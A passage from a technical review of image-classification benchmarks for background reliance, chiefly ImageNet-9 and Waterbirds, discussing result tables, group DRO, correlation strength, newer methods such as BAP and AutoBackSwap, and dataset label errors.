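The repeated strips look artificial. Neural networks can fill holes more convincingly, but Xiao and his co-authors avoided them because such a network may itself have learned correlations and might, for example, fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

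The result is eight versions of the dataset:

| Version | Object | Background | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | Accuracy with both |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | Background, plus the size of the box |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with background tiles | Unchanged | Background, with the box less obvious |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | Background, plus the object's outline |
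| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | Object alone |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | Tiled, from the same class | Object with an agreeing background |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | Tiled, from a random class | Object with an uninformative background |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | Tiled, from the next class on the list | Object with a background that always misleads |

Mixed-Rand is a randomised test set, and Mixed-Next is a reversed one. A larger training set, ImageNet-9L, has about four times as many images because it includes photographs without bounding boxes.

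### Why Mixed-Same is the control

Mixed-Same is the matched control for Mixed-Rand. Images in both sets have the rough edges that GrabCut leaves, sometimes a rim of the original background, and a new background made of a repeated strip. The background gap is Mixed-Same accuracy minus Mixed-Rand accuracy, so the effects of these defects largely cancel out.

Xiao and colleagues tested five networks that had trained on all of ImageNet and five that they trained on ImageNet-9L. The figures are from the preprint of June 2020:

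| Network | Trained on | Original | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 95.6% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 95.8% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | ImageNet | 96.8% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
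| AlexNet | ImageNet-9L | 86.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet-9L | 95.7% | 43.6% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-9L | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet-9L | 97.2% | 45.1% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet-9L | 97.6% | 45.7% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

The gap is 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet networks and 13 to 22 for the others.

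The two versions of ResNet-50 in the table show why the Mixed-Same control matters. The gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points for the ImageNet version and 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 for the ImageNet-9L version, which suggests that the ImageNet-9L version depends more on backgrounds. The drops from Original to Mixed-Rand would hide this difference, since they are 96.2 − 76.3 = 19.9 and 96.3 − 75.6 = 20.7 points. They include the accuracy lost on Mixed-Same, where the background agrees with the object, which is 13.9 points for the ImageNet version and 6.4 for the ImageNet-9L version.

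These gaps slightly understate how much a wrong background lowers accuracy. If the random class can be any of the nine, it matches the object's class in a ninth of the images. Backgrounds that always came from a wrong class would then lower accuracy by about 6.8 and 16.1 points.

The two networks are almost equally accurate on random backgrounds. The ImageNet version has the smaller gap because it is less accurate than the other on Mixed-Same. It gets less help from a matching background, which isn't quite the same as being harder to mislead. The black backgrounds of Only-FG give a rough way to separate help from harm. On those, the ImageNet-9L version scores 84.1%, so a matching background adds 5.8 points and a random one takes away 8.5. (A black background is also unlike anything in the training photographs, so the split is approximate.)

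### How well backgrounds predict the class

To measure how well the background predicts the label, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the three sets without objects. These networks classified between 42% and 49% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. The background is a far less reliable predictor here than in Waterbirds, where it matches the label in 95% of training images.

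The networks scored 54% (Only-BG-B), 50% (Only-BG-T) and 71% (No-FG) on new images of the kind they had trained on. The paper's text gives "around 40-50%" for all of these results, but the No-FG score in the full table is well above that. No-FG probably scored higher because its images keep a black silhouette of the object, and the outline of a bird or a fish reveals a good deal about its class.

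More training data seems to help networks use that outline. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs of ImageNet-9 scored 9 points higher on No-FG than on Only-BG-B, which hides the outline behind a rectangle. The difference was 22 points for a ResNet-50 trained on the larger ImageNet-9L.

### Why do ImageNet networks have a smaller gap?

Xiao and colleagues had two explanations for the smaller gap of the ImageNet networks, and neither held up well. One was that narrow classes force a network to rely on the object, since two breeds of dog may appear on the same lawn. They took 16 narrow classes from each of the nine groups and trained networks to distinguish from 9 to 144 classes. Training on the narrowest classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3, and also lowered accuracy on the original photographs.

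The other explanation was the amount of data. Increasing the training set from a quarter of ImageNet-9's size to four times its size improved accuracy on every test set but barely changed the gap. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's full results, in which ResNet-50 has a gap of 20.2 points after training on ImageNet-9 and 14.3 after training on ImageNet-9L. The lower learning rate in the size experiment may explain the discrepancy. The paper also tested adversarial training, which did not help. It leaves the question open but suggests that the photographs from ImageNet's other classes may matter.

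Those other classes could also affect the score through how answers are marked. A network trained on ImageNet can choose any of 630 classes outside the nine, and some are places, such as a seashore. If "seashore" counts as a mistake, a network could recognise the scenery perfectly and still score low on Only-BG-T. The same answers would lower Mixed-Same accuracy and perhaps the gap. Neither experiment could have detected this, because neither included classes outside the nine.

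### Better networks read backgrounds better and are misled less

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score higher on every version of ImageNet-9, including the ones without objects, and to have smaller background gaps. The table above lists the ImageNet networks in order of ImageNet accuracy, from 67.9% for MobileNet-v3 to 80.0% for DPN-92. With only five networks, the trends are uneven. EfficientNet-b0 does worse on backgrounds alone than the less accurate MobileNet-v3, and ResNet-50 has a smaller gap than both networks with higher ImageNet accuracy.

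Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, independently found the same pattern in 32 networks, using all 1,000 ImageNet classes. When they covered the object with a white patch, ResNet-18 still got 0.9% of the images right, and a much larger network trained on about a billion images got 5.9%, compared with 0.1% by chance. When they instead replaced the background with plain white or a texture, accuracy fell for every network, but less for the better ones. This second test has no counterpart to Mixed-Same, and it is milder than Mixed-Rand because a white background removes the usual scenery without suggesting another class.

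The two trends are compatible because a network can get better at using both the object and the background. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class, with the object contributing 3 units on average and the background 1. When they conflict, the object leads by 2. If a better network gets 6 units from the object and 2 from the background, it does better on bare backgrounds, but the object's lead also grows to 4. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy rose more slowly on bare backgrounds than on the mixed images, which is consistent with this explanation.

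A high score on Only-BG-T is therefore poor evidence that backgrounds will mislead a network. "Noise or Signal" draws the hopeful conclusion that robustness to backgrounds need not reduce accuracy. But it also raises a possible problem with the rising scores on backgrounds alone: either networks need backgrounds to reach their reported accuracy, or ordinary training favours using them, in which case only a different training method would stop networks from relying on them.

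### Images that need their background

Xiao and colleagues tested the same network on three versions of each test photograph: the original, the object on a random background, and the background alone. They say that an image needs its background if the network classifies the original correctly but gets the version with a random background wrong. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9, about 35% of the images needed their background. The opposite case, in which the original background caused the error, occurred in only about 3%.

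The 35% is probably too high, because this comparison leaves out the control, Mixed-Same, in which the object is pasted onto another background from the right class. The same network's accuracy falls from 86.0% on the originals to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, so it classifies at least 12% of the images correctly in the original but not after this change. Many of these presumably also fail on Mixed-Rand and count among the 35%, although a wrong kind of background isn't the reason. The figure also comes from the weaker of the two training sets. When the network is trained on ImageNet-9L, its accuracy falls by 21 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, compared with 32 here.

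### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

Random backgrounds measure a network's average performance. To find the worst case, Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that make a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. They found at least one such background for 87.5% of the objects. The abstract of the version published at ICLR in 2021 rounds this to 88% and otherwise reports the same main findings.

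The 87.5% figure counts an object if even one background fools the model, and most backgrounds rarely do. With insect backgrounds, for example, the search could fool a ResNet-50 on 67% of the other objects. The most effective insect background worked on 52% of them, but a histogram of all the insect backgrounds has a long tail, with few that effective. With random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9L makes errors of any kind on only 24% of the images. The 87.5% is therefore much less informative about unusual scenes that occur by chance than about attackers who can choose the background.

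Searching for the hardest background separately for each image and network also gives every network its own test set, so the results can't be used to rank networks. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, fixed the difficult backgrounds in advance instead. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from another photo collection and split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves. Li used one half to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible assignments of backgrounds to objects, then tested the other half on new photographs. For the 14 of these classifiers that were little affected by pasting alone, accuracy was 50.3% with random assignments and 43.7% with the hardest one.

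Some backgrounds are therefore hard for classifiers in general. But most of the 6.6-point drop came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, the remaining drop was too uncertain to meet Li's standard for transfer.

### Training on random backgrounds

The mixed images can also serve as training data. Each row below is a ResNet-50 trained on one version of ImageNet-9:

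| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Only-BG-T |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 85.95% | 73.80% | 53.58% | 48.77% | 40.54% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.01% | 74.40% | 51.36% | 45.41% | 41.58% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.23% | 71.33% | 71.53% | 71.09% | 14.62% |
| Mixed-Next | 52.32% | 48.49% | 53.28% | 78.07% | 8.22% |

Training on Mixed-Rand removes the link between background and label and eliminates the background gap. Compared with training on the original photographs, it raises accuracy by 18 points on Mixed-Rand (17.3 in the paper's text) and by 22 on Mixed-Next. No other method in the paper reduced the gap more than training on ImageNet did.

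Training with randomised backgrounds lowers accuracy on the original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. Training on Mixed-Same, which keeps the background as a useful cue, still lowers it to 75.0% (second row). This suggests that about 11 of the 12.7 points lost come from training on pasted images of any kind, and only about 2 from randomising the backgrounds. Better cut-outs might recover much of the loss.

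The last row shows the network trained on Mixed-Next, where every object has a background from the next class on the list, so the background predicts the label perfectly. The network learned to use this cue even though the backgrounds have no natural connection with the objects. It scored 78.1% on images with next-class backgrounds but only 48.5% when objects had backgrounds from their own class. On backgrounds alone it scored below chance, presumably because it often answered with the class before the right one.

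### Flaws in the construction

Covering an object with a black rectangle does not hide its size, which is a clue to its class because some classes tend to fill more of the picture than others. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of this clue using networks that could not have learned anything useful from backgrounds. On the background-only sets, a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23%, and one trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15%, compared with 11% for guessing. Object size may therefore explain part of the accuracy from backgrounds alone, but not enough to account for accuracies of 40% or more.

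The cut-outs are also rough. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *XIMAGENET-12*, argue that poor annotation caused the accuracy losses Xiao and his co-authors reported and led them to a wrong conclusion. After refining the outlines of 15,410 ImageNet objects by hand, they found that networks trained and tested without backgrounds lost no accuracy. But the losses in the earlier paper were small under the same conditions. The ResNet-50 trained and tested on Only-FG scored 84.2%, less than 2 points below its counterpart with backgrounds. The large losses occur when a network is trained with backgrounds and tested on objects without them, or with the wrong ones, and precise outlines do not prevent those losses. In *XIMAGENET-12*, eight networks trained on original images scored between 17% and 27% on random backgrounds.

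ImageNet-9 misses some of a network's dependence on backgrounds because its nine classes are broad. An ostrich pasted onto the sea from an albatross photograph counts as a match, because both are birds. Backgrounds that are wrong for the particular species may therefore lower Mixed-Same accuracy, which would make the gap too small. Dogs and other carnivores are separate classes but may well share similar scenery, so a "random" background will sometimes suit the object. On the other hand, mistaking a beagle for a terrier doesn't count as an error, because both are dogs.

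The Mixed-Same control accounts for the artificial look of the images, unless pasting also changes how much a network relies on the scenery. If a ragged edge makes a bird harder to recognise, a network may rely on the scenery more than it would in a real photograph, and the gap would then be too large. Mixed-Same also can't separate the effect of pasting from the effect of a new background of the same class.

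Li added a control for the effect of pasting itself, in which each object was pasted back onto its own surroundings. A classifier failed the check if its number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than eight. Two of the 20 classifiers failed on the first set of photographs and six on the second, even though annotators had outlined the objects. The effect of pasting therefore depends on the classifier, so comparing raw Mixed-Rand scores may partly rank networks by how little pasting affects them.

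Other datasets avoid some of these problems. Bersch and colleagues used better outlines and had people supervise the software that filled in the backgrounds. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) added noise to either the object or the background, which requires no pasting.

A single gap also cannot represent photographs in which the object is small. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that ImageNet objects are mostly near the centre and that their boxes cover about half of the picture on average. They moved and shrank the objects, and placed them either on their own backgrounds, with the hole filled in, or on random ones. For a standard ResNet-50 choosing among all 1,000 classes, with images 224 pixels wide, the results were:

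| Width of the object | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 112 pixels | 65.9% | 46.6% | 64.2% | 46.6% |
| 84 pixels | 56.5% | 28.4% | 52.5% | 27.4% |
| 56 pixels | 38.6% | 8.7% | 32.5% | 7.0% |

The difference between the backgrounds grows from 19 to 30 points as a central object shrinks. Fatima and colleagues conclude that networks also rely more on the background when the object is far from the centre. The results for this ResNet-50 give little support for that, since the differences are slightly smaller when the object is in the corner. A second ResNet-50, trained with more varied versions of its images, has larger differences in the corner for the two larger object sizes. These differences are not background gaps in ImageNet-9's sense, because a photograph's own background fits the object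 better than one from another photograph of the same class.

### Does ImageNet-9 still separate models?

Recent scores are easy to confuse because several datasets have similar names. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek, 2025) introduced a separate collection of 434,121 test images. The name ImageNetBG, without the hyphen, usually refers to a version of ImageNet-9 that failed validity tests by Bell and colleagues. Research on texture bias also uses a "9-class ImageNet" with different classes. The safest way to identify the dataset is by its list of classes, which for ImageNet-9 includes vehicles and instruments.

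Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, tested three image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into features. All three had the same architecture and had learned from the same 92 million captioned images, but with different training objectives. InfoNCE, the objective behind CLIP, and SigLIP both teach a model to tell the right caption from wrong ones. LeVLJEPA instead trains the image features to predict the caption's features, and the reverse, without using wrong captions. Kuhn and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's features, using the original ImageNet-9 photographs:

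| Encoder | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Original minus Mixed-Rand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InfoNCE | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.10 | 18.67 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.06 | 18.09 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.26 | 17.21 |

They conclude that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to backgrounds because it loses the least accuracy compared with the original photographs, but that loss includes the effect of pasting. SigLIP's background gap is 0.2 points smaller than LeVLJEPA's, a difference of about eight of the 4,050 test images. LeVLJEPA is the most accurate on all three sets, but the results do not show that it depends less on backgrounds than SigLIP does.

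ImageNet-9 thus hardly separates these three encoders, whose gaps are within about one point of each other. It does separate networks that differ more, since the gaps in 2020 ranged from 6 to 22 points. The original photographs are now too easy to be of much use, with scores of 96% or 97%, but Mixed-Rand still leaves room for improvement. LeVLJEPA's score on it is less than 2 points above the best in the 2020 table, 78.0%. However, these encoders are modest by 2026 standards. There seem to be no published ImageNet-9 scores for the largest models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether the test would still challenge them.

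Much recent work uses the images in pairs rather than for an overall score. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, include ImageNet-9 among their tests of whether a cue's influence can still be removed after a network has partly processed the image. They find that this influence spreads to other locations in the later layers, so replacing the features at the cue's original position no longer undoes it.

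*DECAF* (You, 2026) compared how 72 networks responded to the same object on different backgrounds. Twenty-four were existing ImageNet classifiers, and the rest were trained on different versions of ImageNet-9. The study gradually revealed the two pictures of a pair and measured how far a network's scores for them diverged along the way. Total divergence was a poor guide to how networks compare, because the ranking depended on how the pictures were revealed. The ranking from sharpening the whole picture and the ranking from uncovering it patch by patch had a correlation of only 0.17 for same-class and random backgrounds. The correlation was 0.86 when only divergence in the same direction as the final difference was counted.

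On the narrower question of whether a random background disrupts a particular answer, the difference between the two finished pictures did better than You's more elaborate measure. It ranked a disrupted pair above an undisrupted one 96% of the time, compared with 93% for You's measure. This matched You's expectation, because the definition of disruption relies on the finished pictures. Such pairs also contain information that the background gap loses, because the gap is a net figure in which an image that a network gets right only on the random background cancels out one that it gets right only on the matching background.

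## Waterbirds: a few counterexamples in the training set

In Waterbirds, unlike ImageNet-9, the strength of the correlation between object and background is known. Bird and background match in 95% of the training images, which leaves 240 counterexamples. The benchmark tests whether a network can learn the right rule from so few.

### How the pictures are made

Sagawa and colleagues took the birds from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with an outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, pelicans and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of scenery photographs. The water scenes show the ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

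In the training set, 95% of the images of each kind of bird have the matching scenery. The test set is randomised, with half of each kind of bird on land and half on water.

The smallest training group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images, so an average weighted by the training proportions can be high even if a network misclassifies nearly all of that group. A network trained with ERM for one pass through the data had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%.

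The validation set has the same balance of backgrounds as the test set. With the training proportions, it would have contained only about 14 waterbirds on land, too few for a reliable comparison. But in their final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose among trained models by worst-group accuracy on this set, which is a form of oracle selection. They acknowledge that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set, which would probably make tuning harder and noisier.

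### Training on the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average error of ERM with the error of the worst group:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g training images in group g. The 56 waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the weight in ERM, but in group DRO they get all of it whenever their average loss is the highest of any group.

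Switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and adjusts it gradually:

1. Draw an image from a randomly chosen group g and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η·ℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network with the gradient of ℓ multiplied by q_g.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, so somebody must identify the spurious cue in advance. The trained network does not need these labels. Group DRO can still help when the group labels are imprecise. On CelebA, where the task is to classify hair colour and the spurious cue is gender, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above ERM's 37.8%.

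A large network can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, without learning a rule that works for new ones. All groups then have a training loss near zero, and the two objectives no longer differ. Group DRO therefore needs *regularisation*, meaning any restriction that keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly. The comparison on Waterbirds used ResNet-50s that had already trained on ImageNet:

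| Setting | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best of a wider search | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Regularisation hurts ERM's worst group because a network that cannot fit every training example lowers its average loss most by fitting the large groups. With the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly even on the training set, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

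Without strong regularisation, group DRO still gains 17 points on Waterbirds, as the first row shows. The paper's text concludes that it brings no improvement in this setting, which is true only of the other two datasets.

The last row includes a correction for small groups, where accuracy tends to be lower on new images than in training. It adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant to tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, the correction raised the worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

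Much of group DRO's advantage comes from training on rare images more often. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network with the ordinary loss but sampled all four groups equally often. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, which is 24 points above ERM, compared with 28 points for group DRO. On their text dataset, however, the same method did slightly worse than ERM.

### How the correlation strength changes the score

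The figure of 95% was a design choice, and ERM's score depends heavily on it. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, made six versions of Waterbirds and trained a ResNet-50 on each:

| Correlation strength | ERM, worst group | ERM, mean of the four groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| 70% | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| 80% | 83.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
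| 95% | 71.3% | 85.6% |
| 99% | 48.7% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 30.3% | 66.8% |

Worst-group accuracy falls by 13 points as the strength rises from 70% to 95%, and by another 41 points from 95% to 100%. In a training set of the original size, a strength of 99% would leave about 11 waterbirds on land. Even those few seem to help, since the network scores 18 points higher than with none. The table gives no margins of error, so small differences, such as the one between 70% and 80%, may be noise.

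The effect of correlation strength also depends on the dataset. On CelebA, the same increase from 70% to 100% lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 62.2% to 40.0%, less than half the drop on Waterbirds.

The results also vary more between studies at 95% correlation than at 100%. At 95%, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 60.0% or 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 71.3% in Ghaznavi and colleagues' and 74.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's. At 100%, the last two studies report 30.3% and 33.4%. One reason for the variation at 95% may be that Ghaznavi and colleagues balanced the two classes during training, which gives more weight to waterbirds. A ten-point gain over another study's ERM baseline on the standard Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence for a new method.

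Some of the scores that Ghaznavi and colleagues report for other methods at correlations of 99% and 100% need qualification. Their own method, which retrains only a network's last layer, scored 86.3% at 100%, but the images used for retraining had a correlation of 95% and so included counterexamples.

Group DRO depends on counterexamples. Without them, it can still raise the weight of one of the two remaining groups, but the background agrees with the label in both. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the counterexamples, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, below ERM's 33.4%.

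### Above 90% without counterexamples

Two methods from 2026 exceed 90% under complete correlation. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, start from the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language model. Their method, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), relies on the idea that such an encoder represents a scene roughly as a sum:

z ≈ v_object + v_background

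Here z is the *embedding*, the list of numbers that the encoder produces for an image. If the sum holds, averaging over many backgrounds should leave the object's part intact and turn the background's part into a constant that is the same for every bird. The method has three steps:

1. Paste a cut-out bird onto 10 random backgrounds, average the 10 embeddings and scale the result to length 1. This is the bird's *anchor*.
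2. Train the encoder so that the same bird on new random backgrounds gets an embedding close to its anchor.
3. Freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to its embeddings of the ordinary Waterbirds training images.

The synthetic images combine about 5,000 CUB birds with 50 categories of scenery from Places, including the ocean. Zaazou and Thomas excluded every bird in the Waterbirds validation and test sets. Waterbirds also uses the CUB photographs, so the remaining birds are essentially its training birds.

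As a control, they trained the encoder on the same kind of synthetic images with ordinary waterbird and landbird labels instead of anchors. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

| Encoder before the linear classifier | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Trained on synthetic images with labels | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
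| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

BAP's results hardly change with the strength of the correlation. The control accounts for 47 of the 67 points that CLIP gains under complete correlation, so much of the improvement may come from exposure to birds on random backgrounds. How much the anchors add depends on the starting encoder. With OpenAI's original CLIP weights, the control reached 87.4% and BAP reached 91.1%.

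The evidence that embeddings are sums is weaker than it looks. Zaazou and Thomas measure the cosine similarity between a scene's embedding and the sum of the embeddings of its two parts, where 1 means the same direction. It averages 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for encoders of similar size trained without captions. But the embeddings of the two parts can already be similar to each other, which raises the score. In the paper's parallel test on text, prompts for an object and for a background have a similarity of 0.71 in SigLIP 2. A joint prompt whose embedding copied one of the two would score about 0.92, and the measured score is 0.93. The image scores need the same check before they can support the claim that embeddings are sums.

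BAP's high score on Waterbirds does not depend on the anchors. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two random directions, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%. Worst-group accuracy was only 11.7% and 7.1% on two pairs of species from CounterAnimal, a collection of natural photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. A model can therefore score above 90% on Waterbirds and still misclassify most of the worst group in natural photographs. Zaazou and Thomas call Waterbirds "in-distribution" for this experiment, because the synthetic images and the test images both show CUB birds pasted onto Places scenes. The full method does better on the natural photographs, where it beats the unchanged encoders by more than 10 points.

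As a side effect, BAP cut CLIP's accuracy at recognising pictures of the ocean from 81% to 1%, and of classrooms from 93% to 0%. Training the whole encoder further on Waterbirds undoes much of the gain, so users have to keep the encoder frozen.

Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, changes the training images instead of the embeddings. In 287 training images, they marked which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain the bird, and they trained a small network to do the same for the other images. A second network fills the hole that each bird leaves in its background. The classifier then trains on birds pasted onto backgrounds from other training images, with random changes in size, position and angle. A ResNet-50 trained this way, without any of the original conflicting images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%.

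The quality of the filling matters little. Even replacing the bird with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points. But accuracy dropped sharply when the marked squares left out the bird's edges, probably because pieces of the old bird then remained in the background and ended up next to a new one. BAP's results fit this explanation. It takes its backgrounds from separate photographs, and trimming the birds' edges lowered its accuracy by only about one point.

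### What the methods learn from outside the labels

Since the labels cannot favour the bird under complete correlation, each successful method must get that preference from somewhere else:

| Method | Information beyond the labelled training images | Worst group, no conflicting images |
|---|---|---:|
| ERM | None | 33.4% |
| ERM with heavy general-purpose augmentation | None specific to backgrounds | 15.9% |
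| Group DRO | The background type of each image | 27.6% |
| An earlier method based on outlines | The exact outline of every bird | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough outlines of 287 birds | 92.2% |
| BAP with CLIP | Outlines of about 5,000 birds, extra scenery, CLIP's pretraining | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, without training on Waterbirds | An instruction to ignore the background | 70.6% |

The first six methods also start from a network already trained on other photographs. That training alone does not solve the problem, as the 24.5% for an unchanged CLIP encoder shows. Labeling each image's background does not solve it either, because the label always agrees with the class. The successful methods also rely on a person's decision that the bird matters and the scenery does not. BAP and AutoBackSwap apply that decision by making new images in which bird and scenery vary independently. These include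 thousands of counterexamples, though neither method uses any from the original dataset.

These scores are good evidence that a known nuisance can be removed with little effort, even when the training set has no exceptions to the rule, but they don't show that a method can discover which feature is spurious. Like the greyscale control on Colored MNIST, both methods remove a cue that somebody has already identified. That may be enough for a biologist with camera-trap photographs, but it would not help with an unknown cue. Zaazou and Thomas also acknowledge that BAP would not work for a cue that is part of the object, such as gender in CelebA.

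Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, received this decision as a written instruction. Roder and Schweighofer report that its performance dropped significantly without the instruction, so its 70.6% score partly measures how well it follows instructions.

### Wrong labels and extra birds

Some of the errors on Waterbirds come from faults in the dataset. *MaskTune* (2022) describes two kinds. Some scenes from Places already contained birds, so a picture labeled "landbird" may also show a waterbird. Some land species are also labeled "waterbird" because of similar names. On a corrected version, worst-group accuracy was 80.8% for ERM and 89.3% for group DRO, a difference of 8.5 points, compared with 28 points in Sagawa and colleagues' final comparison.

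*MaskTune* attributes ERM's improvement over the original 60% to the corrections, but the two figures come from different training runs. Later studies obtained 71% to 75% at the same correlation strength, and the improvement over those results is only 6 to 10 points. A fair estimate would require running the same training code on both versions of the dataset.

The wrong labels probably come from a text search for "tern". Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a related test from CUB photographs with their natural backgrounds in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. Their species list classifies the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee, whose names all contain those letters, as water birds, but the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird.

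If the original Waterbirds has the same three errors, and the species are about equally common, roughly 6% of its waterbirds are mislabeled land birds. A classifier that judged every bird by its true habitat could then score at most about 94% in its worst group. A trained network can exceed that by learning the wrong labels, since they are consistent for each species. The best scores of 2026 are close enough to 94% that small differences between them may be a poor measure of how much classifiers rely on backgrounds.

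Such errors may matter more in the new test. Wang and colleagues study how to correct individual answers of a model that reads both images and text. They asked the model whether each bird was a land or water bird, and kept 500 photographs for which its answer disagreed with the label. A model that correctly calls an Eastern Towhee a land bird is marked wrong, so the selection favours mislabelled species.

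They then corrected the 500 answers and tested the model on other photographs of the same species. After ordinary further training, it was right 85.2% of the time overall but only 60.9% in its worst group, which Wang and colleagues interpret as sensitivity to the background. But the worst group was water birds on water, and accuracy was higher for water birds on land, at 80.6%, so the model was not simply associating water birds with water. If it had originally relied on the background, it would have made most of its mistakes on conflicting examples, and training on those could have taught it the reverse association.

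## Natural and generated backgrounds: tests for vision-language models

In Waterbirds, the background matches the label in 95% of the training images. People outside OpenAI cannot look up the equivalent figure for CLIP, because OpenAI has not released the captioned images used to train it. Those images also have no fixed labels, since a caption may mention the bird, the lake, both or neither. Testers of CLIP therefore cannot set the strength of the correlation, and have to infer the bias from the trained model's mistakes.

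Training CLIP further on a small biased set doesn't solve this, because it mostly tests what the model learns from those few thousand images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that such training sets are ineffective for evaluating pretrained models and that labelling every possible cue in web-scale data is impractical.

The older test images still work as probes, but large models now score well on some of them. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, report that a large CLIP model scored 91.9% on ImageNet-9's random backgrounds without further training, compared with 78.0% for the best network in the 2020 preprint. On Waterbirds, they report a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for CLIP, whereas Roder and Schweighofer found 31.5%. The two teams may have used different versions of CLIP, but Rubinstein and colleagues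 also made the task easier by having CLIP match each image to the name of a bird species and then sorting the results into land and sea birds. Much of the earlier failure may therefore have come from the words "waterbird" and "landbird" rather than the scenery.

### CounterAnimal and the claim about CLIP

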